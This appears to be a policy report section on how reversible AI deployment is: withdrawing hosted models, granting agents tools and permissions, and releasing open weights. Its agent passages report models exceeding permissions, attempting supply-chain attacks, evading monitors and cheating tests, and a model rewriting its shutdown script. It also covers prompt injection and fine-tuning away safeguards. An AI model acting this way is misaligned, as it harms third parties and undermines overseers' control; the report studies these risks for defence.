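The change between August and February shows that a developer can regain the practical power to withdraw a model. By February, OpenAI had made another model the default, given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more warmth, and let users adjust the tone of the answers. Most people switched, although some probably did so because the default had changed rather than because they preferred the new model.

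### What the protest says about attachment

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o in the nine days after the first removal. About 13% described dependence on the model for work, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Users protested in terms of rights in 27.7% of the posts that described OpenAI as taking away their choice, and in 14.9% of the others.

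Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts over eight months. Only 2.3% of the posts that could be classified were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Lai's 1,482 posts came from just 381 accounts. Both samples consist of people who joined a protest, so they explain why some users objected but cannot show how common dependence was.

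Direct measurements are scarcer. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 users of the companion app Replika, which found that their relationships with the chatbot generally formed gradually. This fits the idea that withdrawal gets harder with time, but the sample is small and people choose Replika for companionship. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) disputes the protesters' common complaint that later GPT models had lost their empathy. It also reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its removal.

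A fault that gives a developer reason to withdraw a model can also create resistance to withdrawing it. OpenAI counted less "unhealthy" emotional reliance than with GPT-4o among the improvements in GPT-5. A developer may need to withdraw a model because it makes people reliant on it, and the most reliant users will resist the most.

### Governments and companies

The best evidence of a government becoming locked in to a model comes from the US Department of Defense, although here the customer was trying to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave some, including the Department of Defense, six months to do so, Fortune (2026) reported. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026)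 explains that the technology was already embedded in military platforms.

Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who relied on the old one takes much longer. In March 2026, Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* reported that some military users were stalling and others were preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute was over. It added that recertifying the systems could take months.

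The US Department of Defense missed its end-of-August deadline to stop using Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that officials were still moving classified work to other models. The department confirmed in October that it had stopped, and Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono* puts the delay at about a month.

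TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which relays BBC reporting, says Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for sorting intelligence. Staff were using the model for analysis and to support operations against Iran until the week before the confirmation. La Nación's *Es oficial*, drawing on the same reporting, adds that a former senior official recalled concern about switching to other tools.

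The delay reflects reluctance as well as technical difficulty, and nobody has published how much each contributed. A customer under a presidential order took about seven months to stop using one model. If Anthropic had found a dangerous fault in Claude in that time, switching it off at once would have interrupted wartime intelligence work.

Companies also have to cope with frequent retirements. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, 190 days after GPT-5 had replaced it. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the GPT-5.1 models followed on 11 March. At one replacement every 190 days, a company that needs three weeks to test each new model spends almost six weeks a year on testing. Companies that use the models through OpenAI's API usually have longer before a model is retired. Frequent retirements also prevent customers from building too much on any one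 version.

### OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor

In August 2026, SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, a programming tool that lets users choose among several companies' models. On 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. The 76 days were the most notice OpenAI's contract provided, and it would supply no new models in the meantime.

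OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and gives more developers access to Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX and its customers may use the models and their outputs.

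Cursor did not depend much on OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026), its co-founder, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its users' traffic, but also that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". OpenAI may have needed Cursor more. TechCrunch guessed, according to Clubic, that OpenAI did not want to give up a popular product while trying to raise its revenue before a stock market listing. OpenAI has not explained the reversal, and the new protections may have been reason enough. The case is therefore weak evidence of lock-in, but it shows that an announced withdrawal may not happen.

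### Dependence on one model and on AI

None of this is strictly irreversible. GPT-4o's users moved on, and the Pentagon replaced Claude. Punto Informatico relays a report that Meta and Microsoft asked staff to use Claude less and the companies' own tools more, to save money. Competition makes such changes easier. After OpenAI said it would pull its models from Cursor, an Anthropic co-founder promised more computing power for Claude there, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

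However, competitors can absorb only a limited amount of demand. If a provider with 5% of the market withdraws, the others have to grow by about 5% to replace it, but if a provider with 40% withdraws, they have to grow by 67% and may not have enough chips.

How long reversal takes also matters. If a model is causing serious harm every day and its customers need seven months to replace it, the developer has to choose between letting the harm continue for those seven months and cutting customers off before they have a replacement.

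Dependence on AI as a whole is harder to reverse than dependence on one model. The Pentagon had signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, so it could give up Claude without going back to working by hand. Easy switching between models can deepen dependence on AI as a whole, because a company that can always find another model has less reason to keep its old process or the people who know it.

Skills can fade quickly. In 2025 researchers reported on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop, and the AI recognised images, so the result may not carry over to office work with language models. Still, it suggests that people cannot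 always do a task as well as before when they lose the AI.

Withdrawal can deal with a dangerous fault in a single model, because its users can move to another. If every model of similar ability shares the fault, they have no safer model to move to. A shared fault is plausible, since models from four developers breached outside organisations during tests in 2026.

### Keeping withdrawal possible

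Notice helps users prepare. Wu cites software research recommending that developers mark a feature for removal and tell users about alternatives before removing it. But each day of notice before a safety withdrawal is another day of harm, so a contract that promised 76 days without exception would be dangerous. Contracts should set a long notice period for routine retirements but allow immediate withdrawal for a serious danger, on grounds written down in advance.

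Fixed versions, which do not change after release, let a company test a replacement while its product still works. Wu notes that OpenAI never offered a fixed copy of the last GPT-4o version in ChatGPT, so people who had built on that version could not keep it. But a fixed version also lets customers stay on a model with known faults. Announcing an end date at launch would reduce that risk. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a compromise in which business and university customers can keep some older models for a limited transition period.

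Portability reduces what users lose by switching. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) advises programmers to keep their prompts, project rules, tests and tools independent of any one provider. A partial substitute can still leave large gaps. *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) notes that users with their own OpenAI account could have kept chat in Cursor but not autocomplete or background agents. Portability helps less with emotional attachment. One user Lai quotes had named his companion Rui and insisted that "without the 4o, he's not Rui". Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship into a new model.

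A fallback is reliable only if people practise using it. Suppose a hospital would lose $8 million if its model were withdrawn without warning, and a fallback that prevents the whole loss costs $500,000 a year to keep ready. The fallback pays for itself if the chance of a sudden withdrawal is above one in 16 a year. The managers may well think the chance is lower, but this calculation leaves out the harm to patients.

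That gap justifies a rule for critical services such as hospitals, power grids and military intelligence. An operator should not rely on a model until it has shown that it can run the service without the model for as long as a replacement would take. Judging by the Pentagon's experience, a replacement could take seven months, so a fallback that staff can sustain only for a weekend would not be enough. The rule would let the developer withdraw a dangerous model without endangering the people who depend on these services. It would also delay some useful applications and make others too expensive, so it should cover only services whose interruption could kill people.

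## Granting tools, permissions and autonomy

A customer who builds a business around a hosted model usually gives it access to things like a browser, a company mailbox or a payment card, or permission to run overnight without supervision. These grants don't change the weights, but they change the effects a mistake can have. If a model that only writes text drafts a fraudulent email, a person still has to send it, but a model with access to the mailbox can send it itself.

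Customers can grant a model tools and permissions long after the developer's safety review. In Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a cybersecurity journalist describes giving agents access to files, browser and apps despite being wary of it. No safety reviewer had to approve the access, and within a month the agents were filing expense reports, sorting email and making hair appointments.

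### The same weights with different powers

A browser exposes a model to text written by strangers, which may contain prompt injections (hidden instructions meant to divert an agent from its task). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of these attacks in the company's own tests, up from 96.23%. If attacks succeed independently at that rate, an agent that meets 100 of them has about a 19% chance of obeying at least one, and an agent that meets 1,000 has about an 88% chance. Most web pages contain no attack, so an ordinary user would take a long time to meet that many, but a company running thousands of agents would meet them much sooner.

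The number of hours a model may work alone also clearly affects what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave three OpenAI models a simulated company network to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If AISI had stopped every run after ten hours, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes would not have happened. AISI had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A company with an active security team would be harder to break into.

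Customers are also connecting models to more powerful tools. The main open standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a server is a package of one or more tools for agents. In *How are AI Agents used?*, AISI analysed 177,436 MCP tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that act on other systems, rather than only reading or analysing, rose from 24% to 65% of downloads. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 46 to more than 1,200 in the year to January 2026. Many handle cryptocurrency, where transactions may be irreversible.

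The *2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 widely used agent products, nearly all of which rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Only four of the products have published safety evaluations specific to the agent. The model developer's tests can't replace these evaluations, because each product gives the model different tools and permissions.

A customer can revoke an agent's access to a mailbox in a minute by changing the password, but cannot take back the emails the agent has already sent.

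### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by how fully their effects can be reversed, and gives each class a default rule for when the agent needs permission. The examples below come from databases and Git, a system programmers use to record versions of their files.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
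| R0, no effect | nothing, because nothing outside changes | act freely | view the changes queued for the next version |
| R1, restorable | the agent puts back a recorded earlier state | act, then notify | save a new version in Git |
| R2, compensable | a known further step, at a limited and predictable cost | ask, or stay within an approved budget | create a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask every time | clear the queue of changes |
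| R4, irreversible | recovery is impossible | never act alone | overwrite database records |

An action counts as R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Sending a message to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete it, because the readers may remember it. Actions that change who has access to something are R3. Any action the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. The agent may take an R4 action only if a person authorises it.

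The reversibility classes do not measure severity. NIST, the US standards agency, lists reversibility as one consideration in judging an agent's tools, along with the severity of the possible harm and how much discretion the agent has. Cancelling a thousand hotel bookings might be R2 because the agent could book again at a known cost, but a thousand people could be left without a room in the meantime.

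Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They rated 333 as R0, and 115 (57%) of the other 203, which change something, as R4. These draft ratings were made with AI assistance and are open to dispute. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the drafts, and 67 were higher. The rule for each class is simple, but deciding which class an action belongs to takes judgement.

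In tests of undoing an agent's actions, restoring the saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edits in all eight cases. A method that merges changes kept the colleague's work if the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the decision to a person if they were on the same line. Deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later. An action that could at first be undone safely can therefore become harder to undo as other people build on it, much as a model becomes harder to withdraw when customers depend on it.

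The R4 example was less permanent than its label suggests. When the testers had saved the old values first, they could restore the overwritten records, even after someone had edited a different row. An action's class therefore depends on preparation as well as on the tool.

### A simpler split

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) is about skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people add to an agent. It divides actions into only two classes. An action is reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent copy, and irreversible otherwise. The same change to a file is reversible if the software holds it in a buffer first and irreversible if it doesn't.

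This split is easier to apply because nobody has to judge whether a mistake could be put right with limited loss or effort. But it would require a person to approve both buying a refundable train ticket and publishing a customer database, although only the second deserves much thought.

Metere reduces the number of approval requests by checking skills in advance. A person approves every irreversible action taken with an unverified skill. If a trusted signer has vouched for the skill, the software approves the actions the skill declared beforehand and consults a person or a written policy about any others. A higher level also requires the skill to pass adversarial tests. This makes sense for routine work, but the lower level relies on the signer's reputation, and a skill that passed its tests may still lead an agent to a page containing a prompt injection.

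### One task with three actions

Suppose an agent has to settle a supplier's invoice. It records the invoice in a spreadsheet, makes the payment and emails the supplier to confirm.

| Action | Five classes | Two classes | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit the spreadsheet | R1, if a saved copy exists and no outsider has seen the change | reversible, if the edit goes through the buffer | the agent, which then notifies someone |
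| Pay the supplier | R2 if the agent can get a refund at a known cost, R3 if the bank has to help, R4 in most cryptocurrencies | irreversible | the agent within a budget if R2, otherwise a person |
| Email the supplier | R4 | irreversible | a person |

Sending the email last lets the person approving it check the finished spreadsheet and the payment receipt at the same time. If the agent sends it first and the payment then fails, the supplier has a false confirmation.

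Asking for approval is worth the trouble if:

p × a × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, a is the chance that the reviewer notices, L is the loss if the mistake goes ahead, and c is the loss from stopping to ask. Suppose one action in 200 is wrong and asking takes 20 seconds of someone's time. A bad spreadsheet edit takes five minutes to fix, so the expected loss is 1.5 seconds and asking is a waste of time. If a bad email would reveal other suppliers' bank details and take 100 hours to sort out, the expected loss is 30 minutes, and asking is worthwhile even if the reviewer notices only one bad email in 80.

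### When models go beyond the task

These rules assume that an agent stays within its permissions or stops to ask. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that exceeded their permissions without asking. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

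Unlike the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, these agents did not escape from a sandbox. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and they used it for something else. A week earlier, AISI had published its finding that models cheated in all of its cybersecurity tests. It admits that it did not reconsider its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

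The conditions were unusual because AISI had turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. But agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. AISI cannot tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

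AISI then turned to simulations, which put no outsiders at risk. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) followed up the July incident with 100 simulated scenarios. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) used 90 scenarios, most of which began with a summary of earlier work, as if the model were partway through a long task. Another AI model simulated the environment.

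In tests, GPT-6 Astra completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

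The 29.2% rate does not estimate how often Astra would do this for ordinary customers, because AISI had removed the usual safeguards, designed the scenarios to look for this behaviour and mostly set the model to its highest reasoning effort. Astra may also have noticed that it was in a simulation. The comparison between models is more informative than the rate, since the newest of the three overstepped most often.

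OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about its own models. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both findings could be correct, because AISI set difficult security challenges and OpenAI used its staff's everyday work. A model's good record in one kind of work is therefore weak evidence for giving it freedom in another. Permissions should not pass automatically to the next version, since GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at asking before it acted.

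### Credentials, limits and logs

The simplest precaution is to give an agent less access. An agent that pays invoices needs an account that can open one folder and pay suppliers on a list, but it doesn't need the finance director's password. This works whether the danger comes from a prompt injection, a mistake or the model's own choices. Since July, AISI has been building finer network controls into its cybersecurity exercises, and it now requires a positive reason for internet access. Narrow credentials would not have been enough in July, because the agent created new identities. Limits on which sites an agent can reach would have applied to those identities too.

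A spending limit caps the financial loss:

greatest loss = limit per day × days until someone notices

An agent with a spending limit of $500 a day can lose at most $1,500 if someone notices the problem within three days. The limit does little to prevent other kinds of harm. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in cost $168 to run, which many companies' budgets for a single project would cover.

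Time limits do more against long attacks, as long as nothing carries over from one run to the next. The July agents got around this by leaving accounts and instructions for later runs, and an agent with lasting memory could use it to pass information to its own later runs.

Logs help people find out what happened and what needs restoring. Metere proposes recording each irreversible request, the decision and the result, then checking that every effect in the outside world matches exactly one approved and completed action. A payment with no matching entry would mean the agent had bypassed the controls. But logs don't stop an action, and someone has to look at them. The July behaviour began on the 25th. AISI noticed it on the 28th, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

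OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. A record of the model's actions kept by separate software is therefore better evidence than the model's own account of its reasoning, although a monitor should read both.

### Approval without reading

Human approval fails as a safeguard if people stop reading what they approve. Metere argues that asking a person about every irreversible action becomes "rubber-stamping" at any serious scale. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody had attacked the agent, and found that their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without an interruption.

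An office that gave agents 200 such tasks a day would get about 315 requests. Reading them at 20 seconds each would take a conscientious person an hour and three-quarters a day. Almost all would be harmless, so the person would soon learn that "approve" is nearly always the right choice. The replay involved no human reviewers, so it did not measure how fast their attention would fade.

Requesting approval less often can let more attacks through. A rule that required approval only for the most severe actions would have produced 1,087 requests, 43% fewer than Waghmare and Sufi's system. But it would have stopped only nine of the 29 attacks in which they could identify the harmful action, while their system would have stopped all 29. The narrower rule would therefore catch more attacks only if the shorter list made reviewers more than three times as likely to notice a harmful request. That seems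 unlikely unless the longer list had made them stop reading altogether.

An approval system also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. In AISI's simulation, the automatic reply left the decision to the model. In Metere's design, a request to a person expires after a set time and counts as refused. This will sometimes leave an agent idle overnight, but approving requests because nobody is there to review them would defeat the purpose of requiring approval.

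### When harmless steps combine

Opening a private file and loading a web page are both R0 actions by themselves. But an agent can put text from the file into the address of the page it requests, which sends that text to whoever runs the site. A gate that requires approval only for actions that change something would miss this.

Waghmare and Sufi's system deals with this by tracking the session. Once the agent has read data, any action that could send data out becomes R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. This is why the system covered all 29 attacks, compared with 18 for a simple gate that asked before any change. It asked only nine more times than the gate across the 1,209 harmless runs. The result comes from recordings of a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the 11 extra attacks count only if reading a web page can itself expose the agent or its data.

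The system also needs a rule for when a session ends. If it treats each session separately, one agent can collect information and leave it somewhere for another to send, without either agent breaking a rule by itself.

### Limits and usefulness

People give agents freedom because interruptions are tiresome. A workplace expert told Axios that agents reduce the "psychological cost of action", and requests for approval bring some of it back.

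Better ways to undo actions would help less than one might hope. When Waghmare and Sufi assumed the system saved a copy of a file before each suitable change, requests in the harmless runs fell only from 1,904 to 1,903. About 92% of those runs were customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and phone companies, which mostly involve bookings, orders and accounts. The reduction might be larger in programming, where Git already records each version.

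Tool makers can make some actions easier to undo. If a mail program held each message for ten minutes before sending it, the email in the invoice task would be R1 during that time. A reviewer could read a batch of held messages and stop a bad one. The delay would not matter to a supplier waiting for confirmation, but it would matter to someone using an agent to answer urgent calls for help.

Customers can also make permissions expire. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control of agents should rely more on staged deployment and repeated authorisation than on pre-release tests. Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only during monitored use inside Anthropic, and long runs with network access were hard to test in a short review. A customer could give an agent a mailbox for 30 days, limit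 it to internal messages at first, and read the log before renewing or widening its access.

Few customers will set up these safeguards themselves, and individual users have no security department. Makers of agent products can do it for them by setting defaults: narrow permissions, expiry dates, and treating an unanswered request for approval as a refusal. Customers could still give an agent more freedom, but they would have to do so deliberately.

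## Releasing the weights openly

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, change it and pass it on. By contrast, a developer can switch off a hosted model, and a customer can cancel an agent's permissions.

### Why publication is final

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, put its downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. At that rate, if the site deleted the files a week after someone found a serious flaw, people would have downloaded them about 700,000 times that week. Many of those downloads are probably repeats, but anyone with a surviving copy could post the model again. Bengio and colleagues still consider deletion useful because it stops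 many casual misusers from finding a copy.

The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. This matters much more for misuse than for accidents. If a model writes insecure code by mistake and 80% of its users switch to the corrected version, the fix prevents roughly 80% of the harm. If the model helps people plan attacks, those people will keep the old version, so the fix prevents almost none of the harm.

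The developer also can no longer record how people use the model or ban users. It has only the licence left, which is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

Some of the harm can reach people who never use the model. Companies that build products on published weights inherit the model's flaws. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses that work on similar closed models. Finding those weaknesses on the closed models directly would be harder because of the provider's monitoring.

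### How safeguards come off

The filters around a hosted model are separate software, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. In November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

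Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo this with further training. Casper and colleagues found that designers of tamper-resistant models often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but when other researchers attack the models, the best defences last only several hundred training steps. A step can use several examples, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to distrust a defence that only its designers have tested. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

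People have already trained thousands of versions of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users did so by training a model on harmless-looking data, and standard tests often missed the change.

A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences added after training. One filtering method that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

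Filtering training data seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons. It works poorly for general habits, such as refusing harmful requests, and for narrow scientific topics. Nobody yet knows how well it can work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information. In one experiment, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or scientific paper.

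Even the strongest of these defences may be cheap to defeat. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of hostile training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Defeating a defence ten times as strong would therefore cost an attacker hundreds of dollars. Collecting good training data on a dangerous subject may be harder, but researchers don't know how much of an obstacle that is.

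Developers who claim that a safeguard is durable therefore need to specify the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe attackers before testing by their technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A filtered model might withstand a novice working for a weekend but still be useful to a funded group with a biologist. The safeguard would also have to withstand attackers for years, because their methods improve while the published weights stay the same.

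### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to imitate a skilled attacker by training versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model as a programming agent on exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. It then compared these versions with other open and closed models.

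Bengio and colleagues report that the retrained versions did not reach OpenAI's High capability level. But gpt-oss-120b came close to the best models of the time on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3. The open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 had similar scores, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add to the biological abilities already openly available, and it published the weights anyway.

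This was a much better test than checking whether the finished model refuses harmful requests, because it measured what an attacker could get from the weights. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. They note that OpenAI's attempt at data filtering was ineffective, so the release relied mainly on the model's limited abilities.

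The result applies only to the methods of summer 2025. Researchers may later learn to get more out of the same weights, as they did with GPT-3. If better methods raised a model's score on a dangerous task by five points a year, a model released ten points below the danger level would reach it in two years. A developer that releases weights can't withdraw them, so it needs a wider margin than one that hosts its model.

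Passing a test also gives less certainty than failing one. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, telling the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### What open weights are good for

Open weights have large benefits, some of which come from the developer's loss of control over the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities and small companies can only study or adapt models that others have trained. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. Outside researchers can also examine the model's internals and find flaws that its developer missed. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

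A hospital or law firm can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) lists control over data, cost, and less dependence on a few foreign or proprietary suppliers among companies' reasons for adopting open models. Canada's 2026 AI strategy also treats open models as an alternative to depending on such suppliers.

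Open models also increase competition. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, which pushes its price towards the cost of computing. The owner of a closed model decides who may offer it, so it faces no such competition.

Open weights also protect users from losing access to a model. If GPT-4o's weights had been open, nobody could have taken it away from users who had their own copies. A government order like the one in June 2026 could not have switched off an open Fable 5 on a foreign company's servers. The company might have to host the model itself, but it would not depend on a supplier's decision. Publication protects users in this way because it can't be reversed, which is also what makes it dangerous.

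It is less clear whether openness makes society more resilient to attacks. Defenders can run open models on sensitive systems and use them to build new safety tools. But an attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to guard them all and may not trust an unreliable model with the systems most at risk. Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage, at least for now.

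A rule that held back only the most capable models would preserve most of these benefits. Legal 500 notes that specialised or less capable models are enough for many uses, so organisations can keep closed models for their hardest work. The rule would do more damage to research on how the newest models behave, unless the developer gave vetted researchers access to the weights.

### Marginal risk

People who defend a particular release often argue that it adds little to what attackers can already get. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. When the question is how early an ability becomes public, a simple version is:

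marginal harm = h × T

The marginal harm of a release is h × T, where h is the extra harm per month once anyone can download a model with the ability, and T is the number of months until somebody else would have published an equal one. If h is 10, the marginal harm is 40 when the release comes four months before any equal model, and zero when an equal model is already public.

The argument is therefore strong when a developer publishes something no better than what is already available, but weak when a release goes beyond that, as the first open model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 may have been such a release for cyberattacks.

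Comparisons between models should cover the hardware they need as well as their abilities. A slightly weaker model that runs on a laptop could give far more people access to a dangerous ability than one that needs many expensive chips. A developer that compared only test scores would wrongly conclude that releasing the smaller model added no risk.

T is also hard to estimate because it depends on what other developers decide. Suppose three developers each have a model better than any open one. Each can truthfully say that another will publish within a month, so all three publish. If all of them had waited, no such model would be public. A developer's claim that a release makes no difference is much more convincing when an equal model is already public than when one is only expected.

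Repeated use of the argument can also raise the accepted level of risk. Suppose a rule allows a release if it increases some measure of danger by no more than 3% over the best open model. After 24 releases, each at the limit, the danger would have about doubled (1.03^24 ≈ 2). With two such releases a month, this would take a year, even though every developer had followed the rule. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation. Reviewers could prevent it by also comparing each model with a fixed reference, such as the best open model on a set date, and limiting the total increase from there.

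### What waiting buys

How much a developer gains by withholding a leading model's weights depends on how soon open models catch up. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is about four months. The UK's AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. These estimates use different methods, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much the lag has shrunk. Still, a leading developer that withholds its weights probably delays public access to similar abilities by months rather than years.

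The value of those months depends on how quickly people can prepare. If defenders halve the number of unprotected systems every H months, the share still unprotected after T months is:

share left = 2^(−T/H)

The table uses invented values of H.

| What has to improve | Time to halve the weakness (H) | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browsers and phones that update themselves | 1 month | 6% | 1% |
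| Hospital equipment that staff update by hand | 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| Defences against engineered pathogens | 24 months | 89% | 82% |

Delaying the release of a model's weights by a few months can prevent much of the harm from its ability to find flaws in widely used software, as long as defenders can use the model in the meantime. A delay prevents much less harm when the flaws are in hospital equipment. It does very little against pathogens, because screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling medicines both take much longer to organise. If a model would make an attack with a pathogen much easier, it is more useful to ask whether to release the weights at all than how long to wait.

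The lag also depends on what developers do. Competitors can shorten it by distilling a hosted model and learning from each other's open releases. If the leading open developers also held back their strongest models, the lag would grow and waiting would be more useful. A single developer that withholds a model while the others publish gains only the time the others need to match it.

### DeepSeek's tiers

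Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on a risk assessment and evidence of safety. They complain that, without common standards, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek adopted its own tiers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek assigns a tier separately in each area, because a model that is average overall may still be the strongest in one of them. Approval to host a model on its website doesn't cover publishing the weights, which DeepSeek assesses separately.

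| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing |
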